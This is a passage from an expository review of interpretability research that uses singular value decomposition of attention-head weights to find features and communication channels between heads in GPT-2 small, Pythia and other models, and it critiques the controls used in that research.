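Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, applied SVD to the QK matrices of vision transformers, whose tokens are patches of an image. They treated each pair $(u_k, v_k)$ as two interacting features. Some of the interactions they describe are between the foreground and the background of an image. In many of the models, especially those trained to classify images, they found that early layers attend more to similar tokens, while late layers attend increasingly to dissimilar ones. Attending to similar patches would help group the parts of an object, and attending to dissimilar ones could supply context.

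A QK direction favours similar tokens if $u_k$ and $v_k$ point the same way, since two tokens with the same component then raise each other's score. If they point in opposite directions, it favours tokens that differ. For a whole matrix $M$, the average score of a random unit vector with itself is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot v_k),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $d$ is the size of the residual stream. The left-hand side requires no SVD at all. A general shift from similar to dissimilar tokens is therefore a fact about whole matrices, and it would hold even if the singular directions were an arbitrary way of dividing them. Recognisable pairs such as foreground and background are better evidence for the individual directions.

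### A few terms for each score

Franco and Crovella studied the terms of the sum in GPT-2 small. Under their sparse decomposition hypothesis, if a head's task is to detect a few properties in each of its two tokens, and both tokens have those properties, only a few of the 64 terms should be large.

Their data consisted of 256 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts of 14 to 20 tokens, with 106 different names. They looked only at cases where a head was "firing", meaning it put more than half of its attention on one source token. They left out attention to the first token of the prompt, where heads usually attend when they have nothing useful to move.

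To decide which terms matter, they use a simple rule. They discard as noise the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, and keep the rest. Suppose a head had only seven terms:

$$9,\quad 5,\quad 2,\quad 1,\quad -1,\quad -2,\quad -3 .$$

The score is 11. The three negative terms add up to −6, and adding the 1 and the 2 brings the sum to −3. Adding the 5 would make the sum positive, so the rule stops before it and keeps the 9 and the 5. The terms it keeps are always the largest positive ones, and their sum is at least the full score (here 14 against 11).

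The rule usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often just two or three. In one example, head 8.6 gave a token pair a score of 28.1 and an attention weight of about 0.83, and about six terms supplied the score. The large terms were not always those with the largest singular values. The rule also kept different numbers of terms for heads with different functions.

| Head | Role in the IOI task | Directions kept when firing |
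|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous-token head | Mostly one |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition head | About six, the same ones in most prompts |
| 9.9 | Name mover head | A larger set, with 12 that recur often |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token head | A broad set |

When these heads were not firing, a completely different set of directions accounted for the score, and this set was also small and consistent.

The broad set in head 3.0 is what one would expect from a head that checks whether two tokens are identical. Ideally, such a head would have $u_k = v_k$ in every direction and equal singular values, so that the score was proportional to the inner product of the two tokens within the space the head reads. If the tokens were random unit vectors in that space, a token's inner product with itself would be 1, and its inner product with a different token would typically be about $1/\sqrt m$ in size, where $m$ is the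 number of directions.

With one direction, every inner product is either 1 or −1, so about half of all other tokens would match "John" as well as "John" does. With four directions, the inner product between two different tokens would have a typical size of 0.5, and with 64 it would be about 0.125. An identity test has to compare tokens along many directions at once, because two different tokens can agree along any one of them.

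The singular values of such a head would also all be equal, so it would have no preferred directions, and asking what direction 5 does would make no sense. Head 3.0 is unlikely to be this regular, but the closer a head comes to a pure identity test, the less its individual directions can mean.

The result for head 4.11 is harder to explain. Franco and Crovella suggest that recognising adjacent tokens needs only a one-dimensional feature. But in the sentence about Mary and John, the head has to score "John" above "went" when the query token is "went", and "went" above "John" when the query token is the next one, "to". If "went" and "to" have components of the same sign along $u_k$, a single direction can't produce both orderings, because it ranks the source tokens the same way for each query.

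One possible explanation is that Franco and Crovella decomposed the raw scores. A direction that adds the same large amount to every source token's score would dominate such a decomposition, even though the softmax would cancel its effect. Smaller terms would then determine where head 4.11 attends.

### Would another basis also give short lists?

The selection rule tends to produce short lists because it never keeps a negative term, however large, and each negative term cancels positive ones that would otherwise need an explanation. Franco and Crovella acknowledge that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not fire.

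To see how strong this effect is, suppose the 64 terms were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. Their total would typically be about eight times the size of a single term, since $\sqrt{64} = 8$. For a positive total of that size, the rule would keep four or five terms. It would keep about nine if the total were twice as large, and about fifteen if it were three times as large. Real terms are products of two components and a singular value, which makes a few very large values more likely and the lists even shorter.

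So the finding that the rule usually keeps 20 or fewer terms is not evidence of structure. Lists of two or three terms are more interesting, but we can't tell how surprising they are without a comparison that uses realistic terms.

To check whether the short lists depended on the IOI prompts, Franco and Crovella repeated the count on the first 21 tokens of 256 documents from The Pile, a collection of text for training language models. They again found that heads used few directions. This doesn't rule out the selection rule as the cause, since the rule would shorten lists on any text.

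Head 8.6 keeps using the same directions across prompts, which would not happen if the terms were drawn at random for each prompt. But the repetition doesn't show that the singular basis is special, because similar vectors have their largest components in the same places in any fixed basis. The prompts come from 15 templates, so the residual vectors that reach a head at a given point in the sentence are probably similar.

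Franco and colleagues, in their work on whether singular vectors match features, improved the test in three ways. First, they stopped decomposing raw scores. For a text with $m$ source tokens, they replace the vector of the attended token, $x_j$, with

$$x_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l \neq j} x_l ,$$

which measures how its score differs from the average of the others. They call this relative attention. A direction that treats all source tokens alike now contributes nothing.

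They also measured sparsity without selecting any terms. For $n$ terms $c_1, \dots, c_n$, they compute

$$S = \frac{\left(\frac1n \sum_k |c_k|\right)^2}{\frac1n \sum_k c_k^2} .$$

$S$ equals 1 if all the terms have the same size and $1/n$ if only one is nonzero. If four of 64 terms are equal and the rest are zero, $S$ is $4/64$, or about 0.06. If the terms were drawn at random from a bell curve, $S$ would be about 0.64.

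Their third improvement was to follow a model through training. They ran an IOI prompt through versions of Pythia-160M saved at regular intervals during training. Averaged over the heads in Pythia's IOI circuit, $S$ fell as training went on, so the relative attention became concentrated in fewer directions. The effect was not strong in every head, perhaps because some heads respond to more features than others.

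They also counted how many directions it takes to reach the full relative attention. This count is the earlier selection rule in another form, because the smallest set of terms that reaches the total is what remains after removing the largest set that sums to zero or less. The count was typically between one and four in Pythia by the end of training, and it was small for most heads in GPT-2 small over 128 prompts. These counts are biased towards short lists, as the earlier rule was, but the fall in $S$ is not.

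Franco and colleagues then rotated $U$ and $V$ at random while keeping the singular values, and the fall in $S$ disappeared. The sparsity therefore depends on how the trained directions fit the vectors that the head receives, not just on having a few large singular values.

This comes close to the comparison that the selection rule requires, but it has two gaps. First, the main text does not specify whether the rotation keeps the directions inside the 64-dimensional spaces that the head reads. If it doesn't, the rotated directions would mostly pick up parts of the residual stream that the head does not read. Second, attaching the old singular values to new directions produces a different matrix, and so different scores. The control compares a trained head with a scrambled one, and does not test whether the SVD divides the trained head better than other methods would.

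A stricter control would keep the matrix fixed. Let $R$ be any 64 by 64 rotation, and let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the columns of $U\sqrt\Sigma R$ and $V\sqrt\Sigma R$. Then

$$W_Q W_K^\top = \sum_k a_k b_k^\top ,$$

because $R$ cancels. Every choice of $R$ gives 64 terms that read from the same two spaces and add up to exactly the same score. If the singular directions gave much sparser decompositions than most choices of $R$, that would be strong evidence for using them. Neither Franco and Crovella nor Franco and colleagues report this test among their main experiments.

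The space that a head reads can be informative even if one ignores the individual directions within it. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares heads by how much their 64-dimensional spaces overlap, using a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of basis. In GPT-2 small, the measure recovers known relationships between IOI heads, such as that between the S-inhibition head 8.10 and the name mover 9.6. The paper's random baseline consists of whole random subspaces, so it doesn't test the choice of directions within a subspace either. The results do suggest that some of what singular directions reveal might come from the space they span.

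### Large contributions from small singular values

In the Pythia heads that Franco and colleagues plotted, the directions that contributed most to relative attention often had some of the smallest singular values. This is possible because each direction's term is its singular value multiplied by the two tokens' components along that direction. A direction with singular value 1 and components of 10 and 8 contributes 80, while one with singular value 10 and components of 2 and 1 contributes 20.

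A researcher who reads only the top few QK directions could therefore miss those that matter most for a task. Directions with small singular values are also harder to study individually, because those values are likely to be close together, which makes the directions less stable.

This pattern may not hold for every kind of transformer. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) measures how much each singular direction contributes to interactions between tokens' positions and between their contents. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, a few directions with the largest singular values dominate these interactions. This result averages over many images, while the earlier one concerns particular token pairs in one language task, so the two are not directly comparable.

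### Tracing and editing the selected directions

The selected directions also help to find out which earlier heads influence where a later head looks. Franco and Crovella start from a head that is firing on a token pair and take the set $S$ of directions that their rule keeps. If an earlier head wrote $o$ at the destination token, they estimate its contribution as

$$\sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; (o \cdot u_k),$$

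after rescaling $o$ as the later head's layer normalisation would. For the source token, they use $v_k$ in place of $u_k$. They keep the smallest group of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution, and repeat the process for each of those that is itself firing. This takes a single run of the model per prompt, with no altered prompts for comparison.

Restricting the analysis to selected directions makes it easier to see which heads influence name movers 9.9 and 10.0 at the final "to". With all 64 directions, many heads had high contributions, and the known relationships were not visible. With only the selected directions, the S-inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both name movers, and two more S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, stood out for 9.9.

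They then traced backwards from the three name movers on all 256 prompts and kept only the most frequent connections. This left 21 heads, of which 11 belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, for a precision of 0.52. Recall is 0.69 against the 16 known heads that the trace could have reached, and 0.42 against all 26 known heads.

The ten additional heads are not necessarily mistakes. Without the strict filter, the trace included head 2.8, which attends to the verb in the prompt and which Wang and colleagues did not discuss. When Franco and Crovella removed the signals it sends to later heads, the model's performance on the task changed, so this head probably plays a part.

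They tested individual connections between heads by editing the residual stream. They first projected the earlier head's output onto the selected directions of the later head. Subtracting this projection weakens the connection, and adding it a second time strengthens it. They made the edit either where the earlier head writes, so that every later component could respond, or only in the input of the later head. In both cases they measured the change in the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names.

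Almost all the tested connections behaved as expected. Weakening a connection lowered the logit difference, strengthening it raised the difference, and connections with larger estimated contributions generally had larger effects. The most notable exception was head 9.6, where weakening the inputs to that head alone improved the model's answer. The edits were very small. When an edit was made at the later head, the cosine similarity between the original and edited residual vectors was generally above 0.999, and the vector's length typically changed by less than 1%.

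As a control, Franco and Crovella made the same edits with an equal number of directions chosen at random from those the rule had discarded. This is a fairly weak control, because the rule had already classed those directions as together contributing little or nothing to the score. It shows that the rule separates useful directions from less useful ones within a head, but it doesn't test whether the same rule would have worked as well with a rotated basis.

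### Why singular vectors might match features

Franco and Crovella suggested a reason why training might produce singular directions that correspond to features. Suppose a head needs to give a high score to a pair of vectors $x$ and $y$, written as rows. Among rank-one matrices of a given norm, the one that gives the pair the highest score is proportional to $x^\top y$. Training might therefore build one such term for each pair of features that the head has to match.

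Franco and colleagues tested this idea in a toy model, where the features are known. The model represents each of 20 features as a vector of 10 numbers. A token is a sum of randomly chosen features, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The model learns the feature vectors and a QK matrix at the same time. It must recover the strengths from the token and attend to a token pair when the destination token contains feature 0 and the source token contains feature 1.

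After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value. The corresponding query-side singular vector matched feature 0, and the key-side one matched feature 1. These two features had also become orthogonal to all the others, which shared the remaining eight dimensions. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to match 20 pairs of features, each with a different strength. All 40 features lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the strengths of the pairs.

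The training runs suggest how this happens. In a run with four pairs, the first query-side direction turned towards its feature by about step 1,500. The second settled by about step 4,000, and its feature then abruptly became orthogonal to the first feature. Training seems to pull singular vectors towards features because the head must attend correctly, and to push the features apart because each must be recovered from the mixture.

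Franco and colleagues also proved a result for a head that has to match a single pair of features. Let $f_1, \dots, f_N$ be the features that can occur in the destination token, as row vectors, and suppose that $f_1$ is the one to detect. After training, the QK matrix has rank one, with

$$u_1 \propto G^{-1} f_1^\top, \qquad G = \sum_i f_i^\top f_i ,$$

and the same formula holds on the key side. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $G$ is a multiple of the identity and $u_1$ points exactly along $f_1$. Otherwise it may not. Suppose there are just two features, $f_1 = (1,0)$ and $f_2 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. Then

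$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1} f_1^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This direction is at 45 degrees to $f_1$ and at right angles to $f_2$, so it responds to the first feature but not the second, as the head requires. The singular vector therefore detects the first feature, but it can differ considerably from the vector the model uses to represent it. This is another reason comparing QK directions with token embeddings can give poor token lists.

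Features in real models are not evenly spread. To test how much this matters, Franco and colleagues estimated the unevenness in GPT-2 from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, then gave the toy model fixed features with a similar range of unevenness. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, even near the top of the range. This is a clear match, though a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees. Correcting the singular vectors with $G$ improved the match significantly.

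The alignment also held with rotary position embeddings and when the number of features, the size of the head, the length of the text or the balance between the two training goals changed. It failed when each feature was present in about 4% of tokens or fewer, because paired features then appeared together too rarely for the model to learn the pairs. When the head had more pairs to match than dimensions, some features shared singular vectors, although most singular vectors still matched a feature.

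The toy task favours the SVD by pairing each query feature with exactly one key feature. Suppose instead that a head should attend from feature $f_0$ to either of two orthogonal features, $f_4$ and $f_5$, with equal strength. The matrix for this is a multiple of $f_0^\top (f_4 + f_5)$, which has a single singular direction. Its key side points halfway between the two features and matches neither. Real heads may often need rules of this kind, such as attending to any of several sorts of noun.

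For GPT-2 and Pythia, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with the singular vectors. Franco and colleagues therefore test whether only a few terms are large, as they should be if the singular vectors match features and a token pair contains only a few features that the head responds to. The fall in $S$ during Pythia's training agrees with this prediction, and $S$ fell similarly in the toy model. But sparsity can have other causes. If two features always occur together in the IOI prompts, a head could detect both with one singular vector that lies between them. Its scores would be just as sparse, even though the vector would represent a mixture of the two features.

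Franco and colleagues raise the related possibility that some singular vectors in real models match directions shared by many features rather than any single feature. Checking this would require examining what each direction responds to across a wide range of text, including text unrelated to the task researchers used to find it.

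## Directions as channels between heads

The query-side directions of a name mover head matter only if earlier components, often including another head, have written along them. If an earlier head's writing direction points the same way as a query-side, key-side or reading direction of a later head, the two form a channel through which the earlier head can affect the later one, even with several layers between them.

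### Three routes into a later head

Let $\sigma_k$, $u_k$ and $v_k$ describe an OV direction of the earlier head, and let primes mark a direction of the later one. The earlier head writes $\sigma_k a_k v_k^\top$, where $a_k$ is the activation averaged with the attention weights. If it writes this at destination token $i$, it changes the later head's score for source token $j$, through QK direction $l$, by

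$$\sigma_k\, a_k\, (v_k \cdot u'_l)\, \sigma'_l\, (v'_l \cdot x_j),$$

leaving layer normalisation aside. The inner product $v_k \cdot u'_l$ measures how well the two directions fit.

For example, when the small head from the earlier sections reads $(1,0,0)$, it writes 3 units along $(0,0,1)$ and 1 unit along $(0,1,0)$. Suppose a later head has a single QK direction with singular value 8 and query-side direction $(0,1,0)$, and "Mary" has a component of 2 along its key side. The 1 unit along $(0,1,0)$ adds 16 to the score of "Mary", or 2 after the division by 8. The 3 units along $(0,0,1)$ add nothing, because the later head doesn't read that direction.

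Elhage and colleagues distinguish three routes, according to which part of the later head reads the vector.

| Route | Where the earlier head writes | Overlap that matters | Example in the IOI task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query composition | Destination token | $v_k$ with a query-side direction | S-inhibition head to name mover |
| Key composition | Source token | $v_k$ with a key-side direction | Previous-token head to induction head |
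| Value composition | Source token | $v_k$ with an OV reading direction | Duplicate-token head to S-inhibition head |

### The composition score

To measure from the weights how strongly two heads are connected, Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}.$$

With residual vectors as rows, $W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix. $W_2$ is the later head's QK matrix for query composition, its transpose for key composition, and the later head's OV matrix for value composition. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing the earlier one can write, and it never exceeds 1.

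The small head shows that the score for a whole matrix can be low even when one of its directions matches a later head perfectly. The later head in the example reads only $(0,1,0)$, which is what direction 2 of the small head writes. Scored separately, direction 2 gets 1 and direction 1 gets 0. But direction 2 contributes only 2 of the 20 in the small head's squared Frobenius norm, so the whole matrix scores $\sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.32$.

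In general, the squared score is

$$\mathrm{CS}^2 = \frac{\sum_{k,l} \sigma_k^2\, \sigma_l'^2\, (v_k \cdot u'_l)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\; \sum_l \sigma_l'^2},$$

which is the average of the squared scores of the earlier head's directions, each weighted by $\sigma_k^2$. One strong match among 64 directions can disappear in this average. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each have 64 equal singular values and their directions are random. Their score is typically about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. Now let one writing direction coincide exactly with one query-side direction, while the others stay random. The score of that direction rises to 0.125, but the score of the whole matrix only rises to about 0.039.

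### Narrow channels in GPT-2 small

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found this problem in GPT-2 small, where heads that Wang and colleagues had shown to interact didn't reliably have higher composition scores than random heads. Merullo and colleagues then scored each singular direction of the earlier head separately against the whole matrix of the later one. They name a direction by adding a third number, counted from zero, to the head's name, so 8.6.2 is the direction of head 8.6 with the third-largest singular value.

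Composition scores between heads are much clearer when computed for individual directions than for whole matrices. Direction 8.6.2 of the S-inhibition head 8.6 scores five standard deviations above the average for that head's directions when paired with the QK matrix of name mover 9.9. The other S-inhibition heads also each have a dominant direction. For value composition, two directions of the duplicate-token head 3.0 stand out when paired with the S-inhibition head 7.9. In long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separate repeated tokens from the rest fairly well.

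For key composition, however, no single direction stands out in the previous-token head 4.11, which feeds the induction head 5.5. One likely reason is that an induction head has to identify the preceding token, which takes many directions.

To test whether the channels matter, Merullo and colleagues zeroed one singular value at a time. They measured head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong one. Removing an S-inhibition head's best-matching direction generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, but had little effect in head 7.3.

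The reverse test kept one direction in each S-inhibition head and deleted the rest. With the best-matching directions, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. With the directions that have the largest singular values, it fell to 0.04. A match with the later head is a much better guide to this function than the size of the singular value. But even the best-matching directions alone preserved less than half of the effect.

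### What the inhibition channel carries

An OV direction can only write along a line, so a researcher can replace a head's output with a chosen point on that line and observe the effect. Merullo and colleagues did this on 200 IOI prompts, half of which named the correct person first (as in "Mary and John", where Mary is correct) and half second.

Whichever name was correct, moving the output of head 8.10 one way along direction 8.10.1 made the name mover avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second. The replacement bypasses the head's own attention, so the inserted vector contains no information about either name. The channel therefore carries the position of the name to avoid, which agrees with the larger positional signal that Wang and colleagues had found.

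The duplicate-token channel behaves similarly, but in two dimensions. Adding its vectors to a name's residual stream, or subtracting them from it, just before the S-inhibition heads changes which name the model avoids. Random heads and unrelated directions did not control this choice in the same way.

Changing a subspace can alter a model's behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use, a problem that Makelov and colleagues call the subspace illusion. To address it, Merullo and colleagues swapped the inhibition signals between nearly identical prompts. The model's preference for the correct name, measured by the difference in logits, fell by 97.5% on average, and 35% of the swaps changed the answer as intended. A vector that Makelov and colleagues had optimised directly for the task reached 111.5% and 45.1%. The two sets of results are close, considering that the SVD directions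 come from the weights. A complete reversal of the preference would be a fall of 200%, about twice the average fall from the swaps.

Pythia-160M has a channel like the one in GPT-2. Its S-inhibition head 6.6 sends most of its signal to name mover 9.5 through one direction, 6.6.2. Adding this direction from the final model to earlier training checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

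### Recalling an item from a list

On ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. Merullo and colleagues therefore designed a task called the Laundry List, with 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. The first sentence of each prompt lists several objects to buy. The second repeats them in a shuffled order, the order of buying, but omits the last one, which the model has to supply.

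GPT-2 small tends to answer with the last object on the list, whether or not it is correct, and its accuracy falls as the list gets longer. A single inhibition direction can't fix this, because moving along it mostly switches the name mover's attention between the first and last objects. The researchers then varied three directions together, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They tried values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 for each direction and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most.

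The three-dimensional space divides into regions, one for each position in the list. As lists get longer, the regions for the middle positions get thinner, and at around nine or ten items the regions begin to break up. The model may therefore have trouble with long lists because the channel has too little room to point to each item separately.

Setting the three directions to the region for the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The researchers chose the region from the position of the correct answer, in effect telling the model which item to pick. The gain shows that the channel can direct recall, but the method works only when the answer is already known.

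The experiment also covers only a small model. Larger OPT and Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, do worse as lists get longer too, though their performance drops more slowly. Merullo and colleagues didn't establish whether those models use the same mechanism.

### Comparing whole subspaces

The failure to find a channel for key composition suggests that some connections are too wide for a search that looks at one direction at a time. Yamagiwa and colleagues take the opposite approach with their projection kernel, which measures the overlap between everything one head can write and everything another can read. For query composition, it equals

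$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{k,l} (v_k \cdot u'_l)^2 .$$

This is the numerator of the squared composition score with every singular value set to 1. It ranges from 0 to 64 in GPT-2 small. If the two spaces share some directions exactly and are otherwise orthogonal, it equals the number of shared directions.

Ignoring singular values helps because the directions that matter for a task often have small ones, while the composition score gives most weight to the largest. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that preprocessing the weights differently changes the composition score substantially. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures give similar rankings, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that drop comes from the selection, since a pair can enter the group by scoring high on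 only one measure.

In a two-layer model without MLPs, the projection kernel identifies the connections from both leading previous-token heads to the main induction head, while the composition score is high for only one of the two. In GPT-2 small, the kernel gives high key-composition scores to pairs of previous-token and induction heads. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant direction in this kind of connection. Together, these results would fit a wide channel. However, head 4.11 has high scores with many later heads, so a high score with one of them is weak evidence of a special connection.

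The results are poor for value composition, where only one of the 20 highest scores connects two heads with known roles, and it isn't the connection from head 3.0 to head 7.9. The projection kernel also dilutes the signal from narrow channels. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 small have a kernel of about 5.3, and making one pair of directions coincide exactly raises it only to about 6.2. Searching by single directions suits narrow channels and the kernel suits wide ones, so a connection that one method misses may still exist.

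Another practical advantage of the projection kernel is that it works in models with rotary position embeddings. Merullo and colleagues couldn't compute query and key composition scores in these models because of the rotation between the query and key weights. The kernel avoids this problem by using the query or key weights alone. Yamagiwa and colleagues also applied it to Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, one such model.

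### Tracing the channels that a prompt uses

The measures so far compare weights, so they can't show which channels the model uses on a particular text. To find what caused a head to attend to a token, Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, search for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had not written to that subspace. Their method, ACC, builds on the sparse decomposition of scores described in the previous section and needs only one run of the model per prompt.

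ACC chooses the components and the subspace separately, and it replaces the softmax with relative attention, which is linear. Its successor, ACC++, changes both. Franco and colleagues treat every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate, and they measure effects on the real attention weight. For the destination token, the steps are:

1. Choose a head, a destination token and a source token $s$ that gets a large share of the attention.
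2. Split the destination token's residual vector into the outputs $o_c$ of all earlier components, including the embedding, heads and MLPs.
3. Project each output on each query-side direction. Candidate $(c,k)$ adds $C_j = \sigma_k (o_c \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)/8$ to the scaled score of source token $j$ in GPT-2 small.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight of $s$, using integrated gradients.
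5. Remove candidates from the top of the ranking, recomputing the attention weight after each one, until it falls below a threshold.

For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, this means ranking about 7,500 candidates. The source side works the same way with key-side directions, except that the method removes a candidate from all source tokens at once, because those tokens compete for attention.

Integrated gradients is a way to divide a change in a model's output among its causes. Here the method multiplies all the scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1, so attention starts out evenly spread and ends at its true values. If $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight of token $j$ along the way, a candidate's share is

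$$\int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_s - \sum_j p_j(t)\, C_j\Big)\,dt .$$

The term in brackets compares how much the candidate adds to the chosen token's score with how much it adds on average to the scores of all tokens. Suppose three candidates add the following amounts to the scores of "Mary" and "John".

| Candidate | "Mary" | "John" | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
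| C | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |

The attention weight on "Mary" is 0.98, which is 0.48 above an even split. Candidate B contributes most to the score but gets no share of that 0.48, because it raises the scores of both names equally. Removing A lowers the weight to 0.73, and removing C as well lowers it to 0.50. With a threshold of 0.6, the method would return A and C.

For the IOI prompts, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, or about 0.17 for 15 tokens. A lower threshold produces larger graphs. The method calculates the ranking for removal only once, so it doesn't always find the smallest possible set.

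ACC++ traces a whole prompt by starting with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It applies the five steps to each head among them, then to the heads it finds, and continues until nothing is left to trace. The result is a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the signals between them.

| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
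| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gender pronouns, Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |

In the gender task, the model must predict "he" or "she" after a name, and in the greater-than task, it must predict a year later than the one in the prompt. The smaller graphs overlap with circuits that other researchers had found about as well as ACC's graphs do, so much of what ACC included was probably unnecessary.

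Most signals in the ACC++ graphs use a single singular direction. This resembles the narrow inhibition channel, but it partly follows from the method, because every candidate has exactly one direction and the search stops as soon as the attention weight is low enough. Editing the model gives better evidence. Removing or strengthening the selected signals changed performance on the IOI task much more than the same edits to random signals, even though the edits hardly changed the residual vectors.

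### Different prompts and languages

Because ACC++ produces a separate graph for each prompt, it can show whether a model always solves a task the same way. Franco and colleagues used 3,000 IOI prompts, made from 15 sentence templates with the correct name either first or second. They described each graph as a set of edges with their singular directions and grouped the graphs by how much their sets overlapped.

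In GPT-2 small, the graphs form two clear groups, according to which name comes first. In Pythia-160M they group mainly by the wording of the template, and in Gemma-2 2B they do not group cleanly by either. The groups are less distinct if the description lists only the components or only the edges, so the directions add information that a list of heads lacks.

Head 9.9 appears in both GPT-2 groups but receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that a language model labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", which makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the signals in the graph have vaguer labels, such as tokens that complete a structure.

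The combined signals that reach head 9.9 at the final "to" in these two cases have a negative cosine similarity. This fits the earlier finding that an inhibition direction has opposite signs for the first and second name. But the sets list only which directions a graph uses, not their signs, so a change of sign can't explain the two groups, and GPT-2 must also be using different channels.

Franco and colleagues translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced 800 prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model. Mostly the same heads and MLPs appeared in every language. The graphs grouped first by name order and then by language, so the same components often use different directions in different languages.

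Languages with closer grammar or ancestry also had more similar graphs, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 in mGPT and slightly lower ones in Gemma-2 2B. These figures come from only six pairs of languages. Three include English and the other three compare Romance languages with each other, so the correlations may mostly reflect the difference between English and the Romance languages.

### What a match in the weights leaves out

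A channel between two heads carries a signal only when the text activates it. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang et al., 2026) describes two gates inside a single head: the destination and source tokens must together activate a QK direction, and the source token must also activate an OV reading direction.

Cho and colleagues illustrate this with head 25 of layer 11 in Llama 3.2-1B. Its second QK direction matches words such as "pumpkin" on the query side with words about seasonal events, such as "Halloween", on the key side. Two of its OV reading directions respond to Christmas and Halloween, so the head can pass the idea of Halloween on to "pumpkin". When they set the singular value of the QK direction to zero, the attention between these words weakened. Their account leaves out the rotary embeddings that Llama uses, so it only approximates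 how the head matches tokens.

They also found that some words are more likely to open these gates. They measured how much each of 800 words changed a model's answers to 150 questions. Words with larger effects, such as the names of famous people, tended to have larger components along the top key-side and OV reading directions. So a matching writing direction in an earlier head is only one of several conditions, and the others depend on the text.

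In GPT-2 small, direction 8.3.0 of head 8.3 has the highest composition score with name mover head 9.9 of any direction that Merullo and colleagues tested in earlier layers, but removing it changed the inhibition measure on IOI prompts by less than 0.01. The channel seems to have another use. Head 8.3 gives about 35% of its attention to a noun that suits the current verb, such as "book" after "reading", and only about 5% to one that doesn't. Adding a large multiple of the direction to the residual stream raised head 9.9's attention to the tokens that head 8.3 attended to, but only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect was inconsistent.

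Composition scores also omit the sign of each inner product, because they square it. Two heads can have a high score whether the earlier head strengthens or weakens the later head's attention to a token.

Other components can also interfere with a channel. Any of the 36 heads and four MLPs between head 3.0 and head 7.9 can write along the same direction. They can cancel what head 3.0 wrote by adding the opposite vector, or read it and write something new that head 7.9 reads. A composition score covers only the direct path between the two heads, so it does not include these effects.

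If the attention weights stay fixed, an analyst can include a path through another head by multiplying that head's OV matrix into the product. MLPs are harder to include because they are nonlinear. An MLP's response to one direction depends on the rest of the residual vector, so no single matrix describes what it does with a head's output on every text.

ACC++ handles part of this problem by including MLP outputs among its candidates, and they often matter. In GPT-2 small, for example, five MLPs and one head mark the name "Justin" as a proper noun, which helps later heads attend to it. When Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas". But ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write its signal, so if an earlier head affected head 18.5 only through that MLP,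 the graph would not show the connection.

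## Changing one direction compared with removing a head

Researchers first identified most of the heads in these channels by ablation, which means removing a whole head from the model and measuring how the output changes. Changing one singular direction is a finer version of the same experiment. It can separate effects that ablation combines, but it has several of the same problems.

### Three ways to remove a head

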